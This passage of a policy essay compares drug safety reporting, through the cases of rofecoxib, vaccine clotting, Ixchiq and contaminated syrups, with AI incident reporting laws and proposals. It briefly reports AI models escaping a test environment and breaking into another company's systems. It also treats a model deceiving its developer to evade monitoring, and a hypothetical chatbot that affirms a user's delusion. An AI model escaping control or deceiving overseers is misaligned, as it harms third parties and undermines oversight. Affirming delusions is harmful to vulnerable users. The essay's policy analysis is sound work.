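Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, later pooled the trials in the order they had finished. By the end of 2000 the trials covered 20,742 patients, and those on rofecoxib had 2.3 times the heart attack risk of the other patients. The result didn't seem to depend on whether the other patients had taken naproxen, another painkiller or a placebo. On this evidence, anyone pooling the trials could have seen the danger almost four years before the drug left the market.

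Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, about a week after it learned the results of a placebo-controlled trial in people with a history of bowel polyps. The trial had recorded heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. Merck acted quickly once the evidence left no other explanation for the harm, but it had kept selling the drug for four and a half years while it waited for that evidence. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

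Case reports contributed little to detecting rofecoxib's heart risk. Zhao, Reynolds and colleagues (2001) compared reports in the WHO database and found that kidney-related problems, such as fluid retention, were more prominent for rofecoxib than for its rival celecoxib. Some of these researchers worked for a company that sold celecoxib. The finding was a useful hint of heart risk, but heart disease is so common that no count of case reports could have settled whether a drug was causing more of it.

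### The vaccine clotting disorder, 2021

In late February 2021, doctors in Austria and Germany began to see blood clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, in people who had received AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine one or two weeks earlier. These patients also had very few platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. The vaccine uses a modified adenovirus to carry a coronavirus gene into cells.

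Austria stopped using one batch on 7 March after a 49-year-old nurse died. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany did so on 15 March, when it knew of seven cases of clots in the brain's veins among 1.6 million vaccinated people.

EMA at first found nothing unusual. Around 11 March it had 30 reports of blood clots of all kinds among about five million vaccinated people, no more than it would expect without a vaccine. A week later it counted only clots in the brain's veins in people under 50, and found 12 cases within two weeks of vaccination when it expected 1.35. Common kinds of clot had masked the rare kind in the first count, and EMA needed doctors to tell it which kind to look for.

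In March, German specialists advised doctors how to test for the disorder and treat it. On 7 April EMA concluded that the disorder was a very rare side effect. Two days later, *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination* (Greinacher, Thiele and colleagues, 2021) described 11 patients and the antibodies that probably caused their illness.

Knowing the pattern helped American regulators. On 13 April they paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which also uses an adenovirus, after six cases among 6.8 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later.

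Detection could easily have been slower, as Britain's experience shows. Britain had used AstraZeneca's vaccine since January, yet on 18 March its regulator knew of only five cases of the brain clots with low platelets among 11 million vaccinated people. Germany's rate was about ten times as high. Britain's rate was lower partly because it had mostly vaccinated older people, who are less prone to the disorder, but British doctors had probably also missed some cases.

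### Ixchiq, 2024–2026

The Ixchiq vaccine contains a weakened live form of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. The FDA licensed it in November 2023. Its maker, Valneva, had tested it on 3,610 adults, of whom only 346 were 65 or older, according to EMA's *PRAC assessment report on temporary measures* (2025).

The first American report of any side effect, which wasn't serious, arrived on 6 May 2024, according to *Surveillance for adverse events following use of live attenuated chikungunya vaccine* (Hills, Sutter and colleagues, 2025). The first serious report reached VAERS, the American vaccine database, on 26 June 2024. Four more followed between 15 October and 7 November, and a sixth on 31 December, according to *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*, an August 2025 memo by Vinay Prasad, who then headed the FDA's vaccine centre. All six patients were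 men aged 67 or older who had fallen ill within about five days of vaccination, most of them with confusion or other neurological problems.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) alerted doctors in early 2025. On 16 April, its advisory committee supported a precaution for people aged 65 and over, 294 days after the first serious report. That figure overstates the delay, because a single report about a confused 83-year-old with heart and kidney disease is weak evidence. But there were four similar reports by 29 October 2024, still 169 days before the committee supported the precaution.

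Hills and colleagues estimated a rate of 82 serious cases per 100,000 vaccinated people aged 65 and over, with a 95% confidence interval from 30 to 180. At that rate, there was only about a 25% chance that any of the 346 older people in Valneva's trials would have a serious case. One of them, a 66-year-old man who went into hospital with an irregular heartbeat, may have had one.

On 5 March 2025, during a chikungunya epidemic on La Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, France's health authority, the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), published advice on using Ixchiq there. The campaign gave priority to people aged 65 and over. All six American reports had been in VAERS for at least two months. Yet HAS's *Avis n°2025.0022/DC/SESPEV du 25 avril 2025* (2025) described the safety data behind the March advice as mainly short-lived symptoms such as fever, and cited the American cases only from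 the meeting of 16 April. A direct warning from the US government in January would have let France weigh the danger before vaccinating older people, though it might still have started with them because they are most at risk from the disease.

The next events happened much faster. The table takes the patient's history from *Fatal Adverse Event After VLA1553 Chikungunya Vaccination in an Elderly Patient* (Mosnier, Jaffar-Bandjee and colleagues, 2025) and the French government's dates from *Les autorités sanitaires retirent les personnes de 65 ans et plus* (ARS Mayotte, 2025). It also draws on the regulators' records.

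| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 April | An 84-year-old man on La Réunion receives Ixchiq |
| 7 April | He develops fatigue, joint pain and a mild fever |
| 9–10 April | He goes to hospital, confused and with a fever of 40°C |
| 12 April | A test finds chikungunya virus in his blood |
| 18 April | He dies |
| 23 April | The French medicines regulator tells the health ministry of two serious cases, including his |
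| 25 April | HAS advises suspending vaccination of people aged 65 and over |
| 26 April | The ministry announces that it has removed them from the campaign |
| 28 April | Valneva alerts EMA to two serious cases |
| 29 April | EMA starts a signal procedure |
| 7 May | EMA's safety committee recommends a temporary restriction for people aged 65 and over |
| 9 May | The FDA and CDC recommend a pause for people aged 60 and over |

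France acted three days after the ministry heard of the cases. Before that, 16 days had passed since the man's first symptoms while his doctors worked out what was wrong. The laboratory sequenced the virus in his blood and spinal fluid and found that it was the vaccine strain. Without that result, his doctors could easily have blamed the island's chikungunya epidemic, which had more than 44,000 confirmed cases. The sequencing made this one case far more convincing than even many reports of heart attacks after rofecoxib.

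Valneva sent its alert through the fast route for emerging safety issues, but two days after the French announcement. It may still have met the three-working-day deadline, which would have been 28 April if Valneva had recognised the problem on 23 April.

EudraVigilance helped EMA assess the signal but didn't provide the first warning. On 2 May, a week after France had acted, EMA's staff found 52 cases in the database, 20 of them serious, including one woman who had never received the vaccine. The search gave the committee details from several countries to compare. EMA's annual report fairly credits EudraVigilance analysis with "a central role" in assessing the signal.

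Individual reports arrived more slowly than the news. The 84-year-old's case reached VAERS on 5 May, 17 days after his death. EMA's search had found a second death, of a 77-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. A report of what appears to be the same case reached VAERS on 16 May, but it gave the start of symptoms as eight days after vaccination instead of two. A difference like that could cause a program looking for duplicates to miss the match.

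After May, the regulators disagreed about what the evidence meant. The EU lifted its age restriction in July, but EMA's *Ixchiq* (2025) advised using the vaccine at any age only where there was a significant risk of infection. The FDA changed the American label on 6 August and suspended the licence on 22 August, the date given in *Post-licensure Safety of the Live-Attenuated Chikungunya Vaccine in Older Adults*. Between those dates, its staff searched VAERS again and found four more serious reports from abroad, including one about a 55-year-old man. Prasad took this as further evidence that the danger wasn't limited to older people.

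The memo's conclusion is firmer than its figures support. The FDA's model assumed 485 serious events per 100,000 doses in people aged 12 to 64 and 250 in older people. The memo's counts of reports work out to about 21 per 100,000 in people under 65 and 136 in older people. For a six-month stay in an epidemic like La Réunion's, the model predicted that vaccination would prevent 41 hospital admissions per 100,000 in the younger group and 220 in the older one. The vaccine therefore looks harmful at the model's rates but beneficial at the reported ones. If about half the serious cases went unreported, which is quite possible, the benefit disappears. For a trip of up to four weeks, the vaccine looks harmful at either set of rates.

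Valneva asked the FDA to revoke the licence in January 2026, according to FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment* (2026). In February, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), limited the vaccine to healthier adults under 60. By October it had revoked the licence after reviewing data that were already known, as Valneva (2026) announced. The vaccine kept its licences in the EU, Canada and Brazil. France had taken three days to protect the people most at risk, but 17 months later regulators still disagreed on whether anyone should have the vaccine.

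### Contaminated syrups, 2022–2025

Diethylene glycol, a solvent used in antifreeze, can contaminate the liquid base of children's syrups and destroy the kidneys of those who take them. Such contamination is a manufacturing fault, not a side effect of the medicine, and WHO handles it through a separate system for substandard and falsified products.

In The Gambia, children began falling ill in June 2022, and in late July a children's kidney specialist at the main teaching hospital alerted the health ministry. About ten weeks later, on 5 October, WHO issued a global alert. It followed with alerts about syrups in Indonesia in November and in Uzbekistan in January. WHO said at least seven countries had reported incidents within four months, with more than 300 deaths in three of them.

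Finding the cause took much of the time. WHO's list of lessons from these incidents included delays in linking the kidney injuries to medicines and difficulty getting quick, accurate laboratory results. A doctor who sees a feverish child with failing kidneys will naturally suspect an infection first. Morgan and Bashir explain in *Cough syrup can harm children* that WHO issues an alert only after an independent laboratory confirms that a product is bad, and only if the threat extends beyond one country. An unconfirmed alert could frighten parents away from good medicines, but children can keep taking the bad one while the laboratory tests it.

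WHO was faster in 2025. It learned on 30 September of clusters of sick and dying children in India, where deaths had begun around the start of that month. India's regulator confirmed on 8 October that at least three syrups contained diethylene glycol. WHO published its alert on 13 October, 13 days after it first heard of the clusters, according to its *Medical Product Alert N°5/2025* (2025). By then, Indian states had begun to ban one of the syrups. The South First's *WHO sounds alarm on toxic Indian cough syrups* (2025) put the toll at 23 children or more. It also noted that, according to the Indian regulator, none of the products had been exported, so WHO evidently doesn't always wait for proof that a product has crossed a border before issuing an alert.

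Lasting changes took longer. India moved to make cough syrups prescription-only in June 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cough Syrups To Be Available Only With Doctor's Prescription* (2026).

The earliest warning came when there were no known victims. In November 2023 a routine test by the Maldives regulator found contamination in a Pakistani syrup, and an Australian laboratory confirmed it. The Express Tribune reported that WHO had received no reports of harm from the syrup. Testing the product worked better here than waiting for case reports would have.

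VigiBase is also badly suited to this kind of problem. Its drug dictionary groups brands by active substance, which helps when the substance is to blame. But if one factory's syrup is poisonous, grouping it with every other syrup that contains the same cold remedy hides the pattern. To find it, an analyst would need a reason to search by brand or batch.

### Who gave the first warning

The table separates Ixchiq and the syrups into two episodes each, because the delays were so different.

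| Episode | First warning | Source of the warning | Official action | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rofecoxib | March 2000 | Merck's own trial | Label change, April 2002 | 2 years |
| Vaccine clotting disorder | Early March 2021 | Doctors in Austria | Batch suspended, 7 March 2021 | Days |
| Ixchiq, United States | 26 June 2024 | National database | Precaution, 16 April 2025 | 294 days |
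| Ixchiq, La Réunion | 23 April 2025 | Hospital doctors and the French regulator | Over-65s removed, 26 April 2025 | 3 days |
| Syrups, The Gambia | Late July 2022 | A hospital doctor | WHO alert, 5 October 2022 | About 10 weeks |
| Syrups, India | 30 September 2025 | News of local clusters | WHO alert, 13 October 2025 | 13 days |

VigiBase doesn't appear to have given the first warning in any of the six. That warning came from alert doctors in three and from national data in the American part of the Ixchiq case. Public announcements and direct contact between regulators then spread the news faster than case reports could. The databases were more useful afterwards, when regulators wanted to know how many similar patients there were and who was most at risk.

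This is a poor test of VigiBase, however. A doctor can recognise a dramatic illness soon after an injection unaided, and such illnesses also make famous cases. Uppsala's search of children's reports, by contrast, found side effects that were not dramatic enough to become a crisis but still led to new warnings on labels.

For similar reasons, averaging the delays would be meaningless. The four crises were chosen for contrast, not as a representative sample, and the average would depend heavily on which events mark the start and end of each delay. The American delay over Ixchiq is 294 days counted from the first serious report, but 169 days counted from the fourth. The delay for rofecoxib more than doubles if it is counted to the drug's withdrawal instead of its label change.

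The cases show that a government can act within three days of hearing about a harm. France did so when the illness was unusual and began within days of vaccination, a laboratory test identified the cause, and officials could change the vaccination campaign by announcement. Regulators had none of these advantages with rofecoxib. The cases can't show how often regulators act that quickly, because any list of past crises leaves out harms that nobody has noticed yet. A list drawn up in the 1930s, for example, would have left out aspirin's effect on the stomach.

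## What AI developers must report now, and what happens to the reports

As of December 2026, laws in the European Union and California require AI developers to report some serious incidents, and New York has adopted a law that takes effect in 2027. The EU's most detailed reporting requirement, Article 73 of its AI Act, probably doesn't apply to anyone yet.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because of what they do, such as sorting emergency calls by urgency. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The company that puts the system on the market, called the provider, must report, even if it built the system on another company's model. The table shows the deadlines from *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

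| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states) | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law on fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, even if the deadline is later. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects that its system caused the death. The first report may be incomplete.

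The deadline is counted from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as an ambulance service. If this means the ambulance service's knowledge can start the provider's deadline, a provider that hears of a serious injury 12 days after the ambulance service does has three days left to report it. Drug companies don't have this problem, because day zero depends only on what they and their contractors know.

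The provider must also investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule is sensible because a provider can change an AI system overnight, while a drug company can't change the tablets that patients already have at home.

The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law moved the main rules on sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The official text on EUR-Lex postpones the section that determines which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. Article 73 therefore seems to have nothing to apply to until December 2027.

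Even then, the Act will generally cover an older system only if its design changes significantly. If a company releases a system in November 2027 and never changes it, Article 73 would not require a report even if the system caused a death in 2029.

Guidance on Article 73 has also been slow to arrive. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

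### The most capable models

Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the AI Office. This duty already applies. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on such models. The law firm Freshfields says the draft guidance doesn't cover Article 55 reporting.

Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. This leaves a developer much more room to argue than a fixed limit would, but the AI Office could still call a six-month delay undue. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far when they argue, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, that nobody can breach a duty with no stated period. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models adds deadlines for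 developers that choose to sign it.

California's law, SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how dangerous they are. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

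New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version would have set a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. As of early December 2026, Congress was considering several bills to regulate frontier AI, including the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, but had passed none.

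### Which laws catch danger before harm

Under the AI Act, an event is a serious incident only if harm has already occurred. The harm can be an injury, damage, or a breach of someone's fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
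- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury

The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, so developers can run such tests without having to report every deception they provoke.

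The table applies the two definitions to invented events. Even where the answer is yes, a developer has to report only if the law covers its system or model.

| Event | Serious incident under the AI Act? | Critical safety incident under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the user dies | Yes | Probably not |
| A pharmacist notices the dose and stops the sale | No | No |
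| A thief steals a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Only if this counts as serious harm to property | No |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, if it materially increases catastrophic risk |

Stolen model weights are the oddest case, because a theft meets the definition only once it has led to an injury. California's emergency office would probably want to know about the theft earlier, while there was still time to prevent the injury.

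The EU's code of practice mentions near misses, but Schwab and colleagues explain that the developer first decides whether one matters. It must act only if it has reasonable grounds to believe the event has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The AI Office then learns of it fastest through an update to the developer's safety documents, not an incident report. The EU's fast route for urgent drug problems has the same weakness.

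In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not in future cases. This fits the wording of the Act. A break-in at another company can count as serious harm to property, but if OpenAI had caught the models while they were escaping, there would have been no harm to report. Under SB 53, the break-in would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI, since nothing suggests that it injured anyone.

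### Where a report goes

Suppose that in 2028 an American company releases a new system for sorting emergency calls, built on its own general-purpose model. The company's EU legal representative is in Ireland. In Spain, the system ranks a heart attack as minor and the caller dies. The company has at most 10 days to report the death to the AI Office, which supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the Irish authority, but the provision that requires this does not also require it to inform Spain.

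A Spanish company sells a rival system built on the same American model, and that system makes the same mistake. The company reports to the Spanish authority, which must notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days. If the authority can't finish its investigation without information about the American model, it can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

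The two deaths may have a single cause, but the reports reach the Commission by different routes. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so someone there could put the reports together. However, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has a mandate to consolidate or publish the EU's reports.

Other rules cover some AI incidents. Under Article 73, the provider of an AI medical device reports only breaches of fundamental rights, and it reports deaths under the separate rules for devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have also had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

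The Commission's follow-up to the summer's incidents is an early example of how the system works. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It was still asking for a count four months after the Hugging Face break-in, whereas a drug regulator would normally start with its own database. The questions do show that the Commission reads what it receives and follows it up, which a filing deadline alone can't guarantee.

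Under Articles 73 and 75, which set out these routes, no report goes outside the EU, whereas EMA has to share its drug reports with WHO. In the United States, Mengesha and colleagues note, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires public disclosure. A foreign regulator may therefore first hear of an American incident from the news or from the developer. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur, and that the EU was raising the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

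### Twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues looked for reporting duties in twenty jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026. They included the EU but left out the United States and China, to study places that must govern AI models built elsewhere. They consider a duty enforceable only if it specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens if nobody files it.

Eight of the twenty had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had only the EU's rules. Across the sample, the survey found 27 provisions that required or recommended some kind of report. Only six set a deadline in hours or days, and 19 specified no consequence for failing to report. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force required AI developers to report serious incidents.

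South Korea has binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, but those rules create no channel for incident reports. The only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. The guidelines call for a report when a dangerous incident may be about to happen, which goes further than the AI Act.

Several countries send AI reports through channels built for reporting something else, such as cyberattacks or money laundering. They don't have to set up a new office, and the regulator already has powers over the companies. But these channels usually keep their original reporting criteria, so an AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported, however much harm it does.

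None of the twenty requires anyone to combine reports from different developers. If five companies' models shared a flaw and each company heard of two cases, each would report two problems with its own model, and nobody would be responsible for connecting the ten cases. National drug centres had the same difficulty before they began to pool their reports. Some regulators may compare reports on their own initiative, which the survey wouldn't show because it covers only the rules as written.

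### Substitutes for a global database

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria in 2025. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the criteria include how people were using the system, how autonomous it was, whether several systems were interacting, and whether the AI caused the incident directly or only contributed to it. An initial report on the Commission's template covers less. It gives the product and version involved, when the incident started and ended, what went wrong and the likely cause. The final report gives the definitive cause.

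The Commission has tried to align its monitoring with the OECD's framework where possible, which should make reports easier to compare later. But the framework is only a list of things to record, so it yields no cases unless governments or companies use it.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects cases by searching reputable news media for reports of harm and potential danger. The AI Incident Database relies more on volunteers. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a news story as the source, and editors review it before publication. The database accepts near misses as well as harm, and it has a leaderboard to encourage more submissions.

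The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Schwab and colleagues. VigiBase receives about as many reports every hour as the database recorded in all of 2025. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because one AI incident can involve thousands of people, but there is still little information on AI incidents to search for patterns.

Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents the database held in May 2024. The most common sources were American and British news outlets. Agarwal and Nene also compared the database with another public collection, the AIAAIC Repository, and found only six data fields in common, so merging the two would be difficult.

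The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database miss most harm that never makes the news. Mengesha and colleagues say that such sources favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread problems. They are likely to include a teenager's death linked to a chatbot, but probably not a lending system that wrongly rejects one Portuguese applicant in fifty.

Developers can't find every problem themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. They consider the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting a significant gap, and they propose their own template.

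They also ask whether a failure that recurs should count as one incident or many. Mengesha and colleagues faced this problem when they searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six were about individuals, three were about safety tests, and three were broad accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The estimated number of cases rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, probably mostly because of the three broad accounts. The increase is therefore very weak evidence about whether chatbots became more dangerous.

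Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing the trend in harm with the trend in use. If cases double while use triples, cases per unit of use fall by a third, and they would class the problem as "mitigating" instead of "escalating". The AI Incident Database's yearly total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If AI use grew faster than that, recorded incidents became rarer relative to use, but for most kinds of harm there are no public figures on use of the systems involved.

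## Which AI incidents the chain could carry

Several groups have proposed that governments fill the gaps in AI reporting by copying an established system from another field. Some favour drug reporting, and others favour aviation reporting.

### The case for copying drug reporting

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, argues for "adverse event reporting", the American name for systems like the FDA's. It argues that no safety policy can prevent every serious harm, so governments need a way to learn about the harms that still occur. Such a system can alert a regulator to a new kind of harm that it did not predict. Companies bear a cost only when something goes wrong, and agencies that already regulate cars or medicines can often act on a report without any new AI law.

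They would require developers to report, let users do so voluntarily, and start with a small, tightly defined set of harms, because systems in other fields have collected too many trivial reports. But a tight list would leave out the unforeseen harms that the system is supposed to find. Drug law avoids this problem by specifying how severe the outcome must be but not what kind of illness it is. Ana's reaction counted as serious because it put her in hospital, and any other illness that did so would have counted too. An AI law could define reportable harm in the same way.

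They are less convincing when they suggest that a developer might earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing its model thoroughly and publishing a summary. Drug companies run years of trials and still have to report side effects, because the reports are meant to catch what the trials missed.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues came to adverse event reporting through doubts about the alternatives: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing (*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, 2024). A policy brief on this work, Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), warns that many such rules would either miss their target risk or conflict with other goals. It points to adverse event reporting and third-party audits. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 reporting systems and recommends much the same design as the California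 Report. It would extend existing systems where possible, so the FDA's system would receive reports of faulty AI in medical devices.

These three groups agree partly because they are largely the same people. Six contributors to the California Report also worked on Guha's article, and Gailmard and all three co-authors worked on at least one of the other two publications. Their agreement should count for less than agreement among three separate teams.

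In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow from epidemic monitoring instead. During the Covid-19 pandemic, health officials had to judge from late and incomplete data whether an outbreak was growing or fading. Abraham and colleagues want expert panels to judge each kind of AI harm similarly, placing it in one of six phases that run from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. They tried using statistical models to assign the phases and found the results inadequate, but still useful to the experts. Drug regulators divide the work in a similar way: a computer flags pairs of drugs and side effects, and people decide which ones matter.

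### The case for copying aviation

In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, Ansari (2026) treats drug surveillance as the better pattern for monitoring what AI systems can do once people are using them, and aviation as the better pattern for reporting incidents. In aviation, the airlines, the regulator and the accident investigators are separate organisations, and reporting is separate from blame. Ansari argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. Ansari draws on earlier legal work about the EU's AI Act and accepts that neither field matches AI exactly.

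*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries and explains why aviation's has such a good reputation. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs aviation's best-known scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975.

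Wei and Heim doubt that NASA's voluntary reporting scheme for aviation would work for AI. American railways tried a copy, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete hard with one another and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of aviation's other voluntary schemes also depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

Wei and Heim also found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. Compulsory reporting is better suited to accountability, provided the rules are clear. They cite a study which found that American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches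 even when the thieves had also taken the key.

Whether the drug or the aviation model suits an AI incident depends mainly on the incident. Drug reporting finds patterns in many similar cases, most of which would prove little alone. Aviation investigators study a single event until they understand it. Some AI incidents suit the first approach and others suit the second.

### An AI incident in the E2B format

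The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose covers much of the same information as an E2B drug report. The table matches the main E2B blocks with what an AI report would contain.

| E2B block | Drug report | AI report | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case and sender (C) | Reporter, sender, dates, case numbers | The same | Yes |
| Patient (D) | One person | A person, organisation or computer system | Only if there is one victim |
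| Reactions (E) | Coded illness and its seriousness | Type of harm and its severity | There is no shared dictionary |
| Tests (F) | Laboratory results | Logs of what users typed and what the model did | Yes, if somebody kept the logs |
| Drugs (G) | Product, dose and role | Model, version, settings, tools and role | The product keeps changing |
| Narrative (H) | The story, with the company's opinion kept apart | The same | Yes |

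The template marks each report as initial, follow-up or final and links them by an incident number. The authority that receives the first report issues that number, so a developer reporting the same incident to EU and California authorities would get two unrelated numbers. E2B avoids this by using a worldwide case number. E2B also separates the person who supplied the facts from the company that passes them on, whereas the template has a single block for the reporter. An AI format should copy both features from E2B. Separating the two roles is particularly important because a developer that forwards a complaint about its own model has a reason to soften it.

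**Patient.** The template has separate fields for the number of users and the number of other people affected, and lets the reporter mark each as known, estimated or unknown. This records the scale of an incident but complicates counting reports, because a fault that harms 10,000 people could produce one report from the developer or 10,000 from users. A sensible rule would be for users to file one report per person affected and developers one per fault, and for analysts to count the two separately.

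**Harm.** The template offers seven types of harm and an "other" box, while MedDRA has tens of thousands of terms. "Psychological harm" would cover both a man who believes that a chatbot is a god and a student upset by a rude answer. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to all its entries. AI reports could use MedDRA for illnesses, as it already has terms for delusions, but it wouldn't help classify a deleted database or an unfairly refused loan. Sidhu and colleagues warn that categories based on technology become outdated, and that a scheme designed before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other".

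**Logs.** A log can be better evidence than a blood test, because it can show exactly what the model wrote or did. Sidhu and colleagues want developers to record inputs, outputs, versions and settings. According to Ansari, Google's Vertex AI platform requires 60 days of logging for certain advanced models. If companies kept logs no longer than that, the log would be gone by the time a relative complained three months later. If someone downloads a model and runs it at home, no company may have a log at all.

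Logs are also very private, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Researchers have shown that removing names doesn't always hide people's identities. Ana's hospital sent her blood tests rather than her whole medical record, and a developer could likewise send only the relevant part of a conversation.

**Model.** The template lets the reporter list several AI systems and mark each as the main contributor or another contributor, much as E2B separates suspect drugs from others the patient was taking. But a model's name and version may not be enough to identify what somebody used. Ansari points out that cloud platforms can put their own filters on another company's model, so the same model may answer a question on one platform and refuse it on another. The report would therefore have to name the platform as well.

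### Many users, one kind of harm

Suppose a man spends weeks telling a chatbot that he has found a secret code, and the chatbot keeps agreeing. He stops sleeping and leaves his job, and his sister reports the case. She can supply the four things a valid drug report needs. Like Ana's consultant, she suspects a cause but has no proof.

Suppose a shared database has 1,000 reports about this chatbot, 30 of which mention delusions, and 50,000 about other AI products, 250 of which mention them. Delusions make up 3% of the reports on this chatbot and 0.5% of the rest, so the proportional reporting ratio is 6. The lower bound of the information component is about 1.7, so the pairing of this chatbot with delusions stands out. If the 30 reports came from 15 countries, two from each, no country would have reached the three-report minimum alone. VigiBase was built to find this sort of harm. *Aggregated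 Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) also proposes pooling individual reports to evaluate AI systems in use.

An assessor would then read the cases to check whether the belief began before or during the conversations, whether the chatbot suggested it or only went along with it, and whether the man recovered after he stopped using it. The developer could also send the same messages to the same version of the model many times and see how often it encouraged the belief. Doctors can rarely run a similar test with a drug, because giving it to the patient again could be dangerous.

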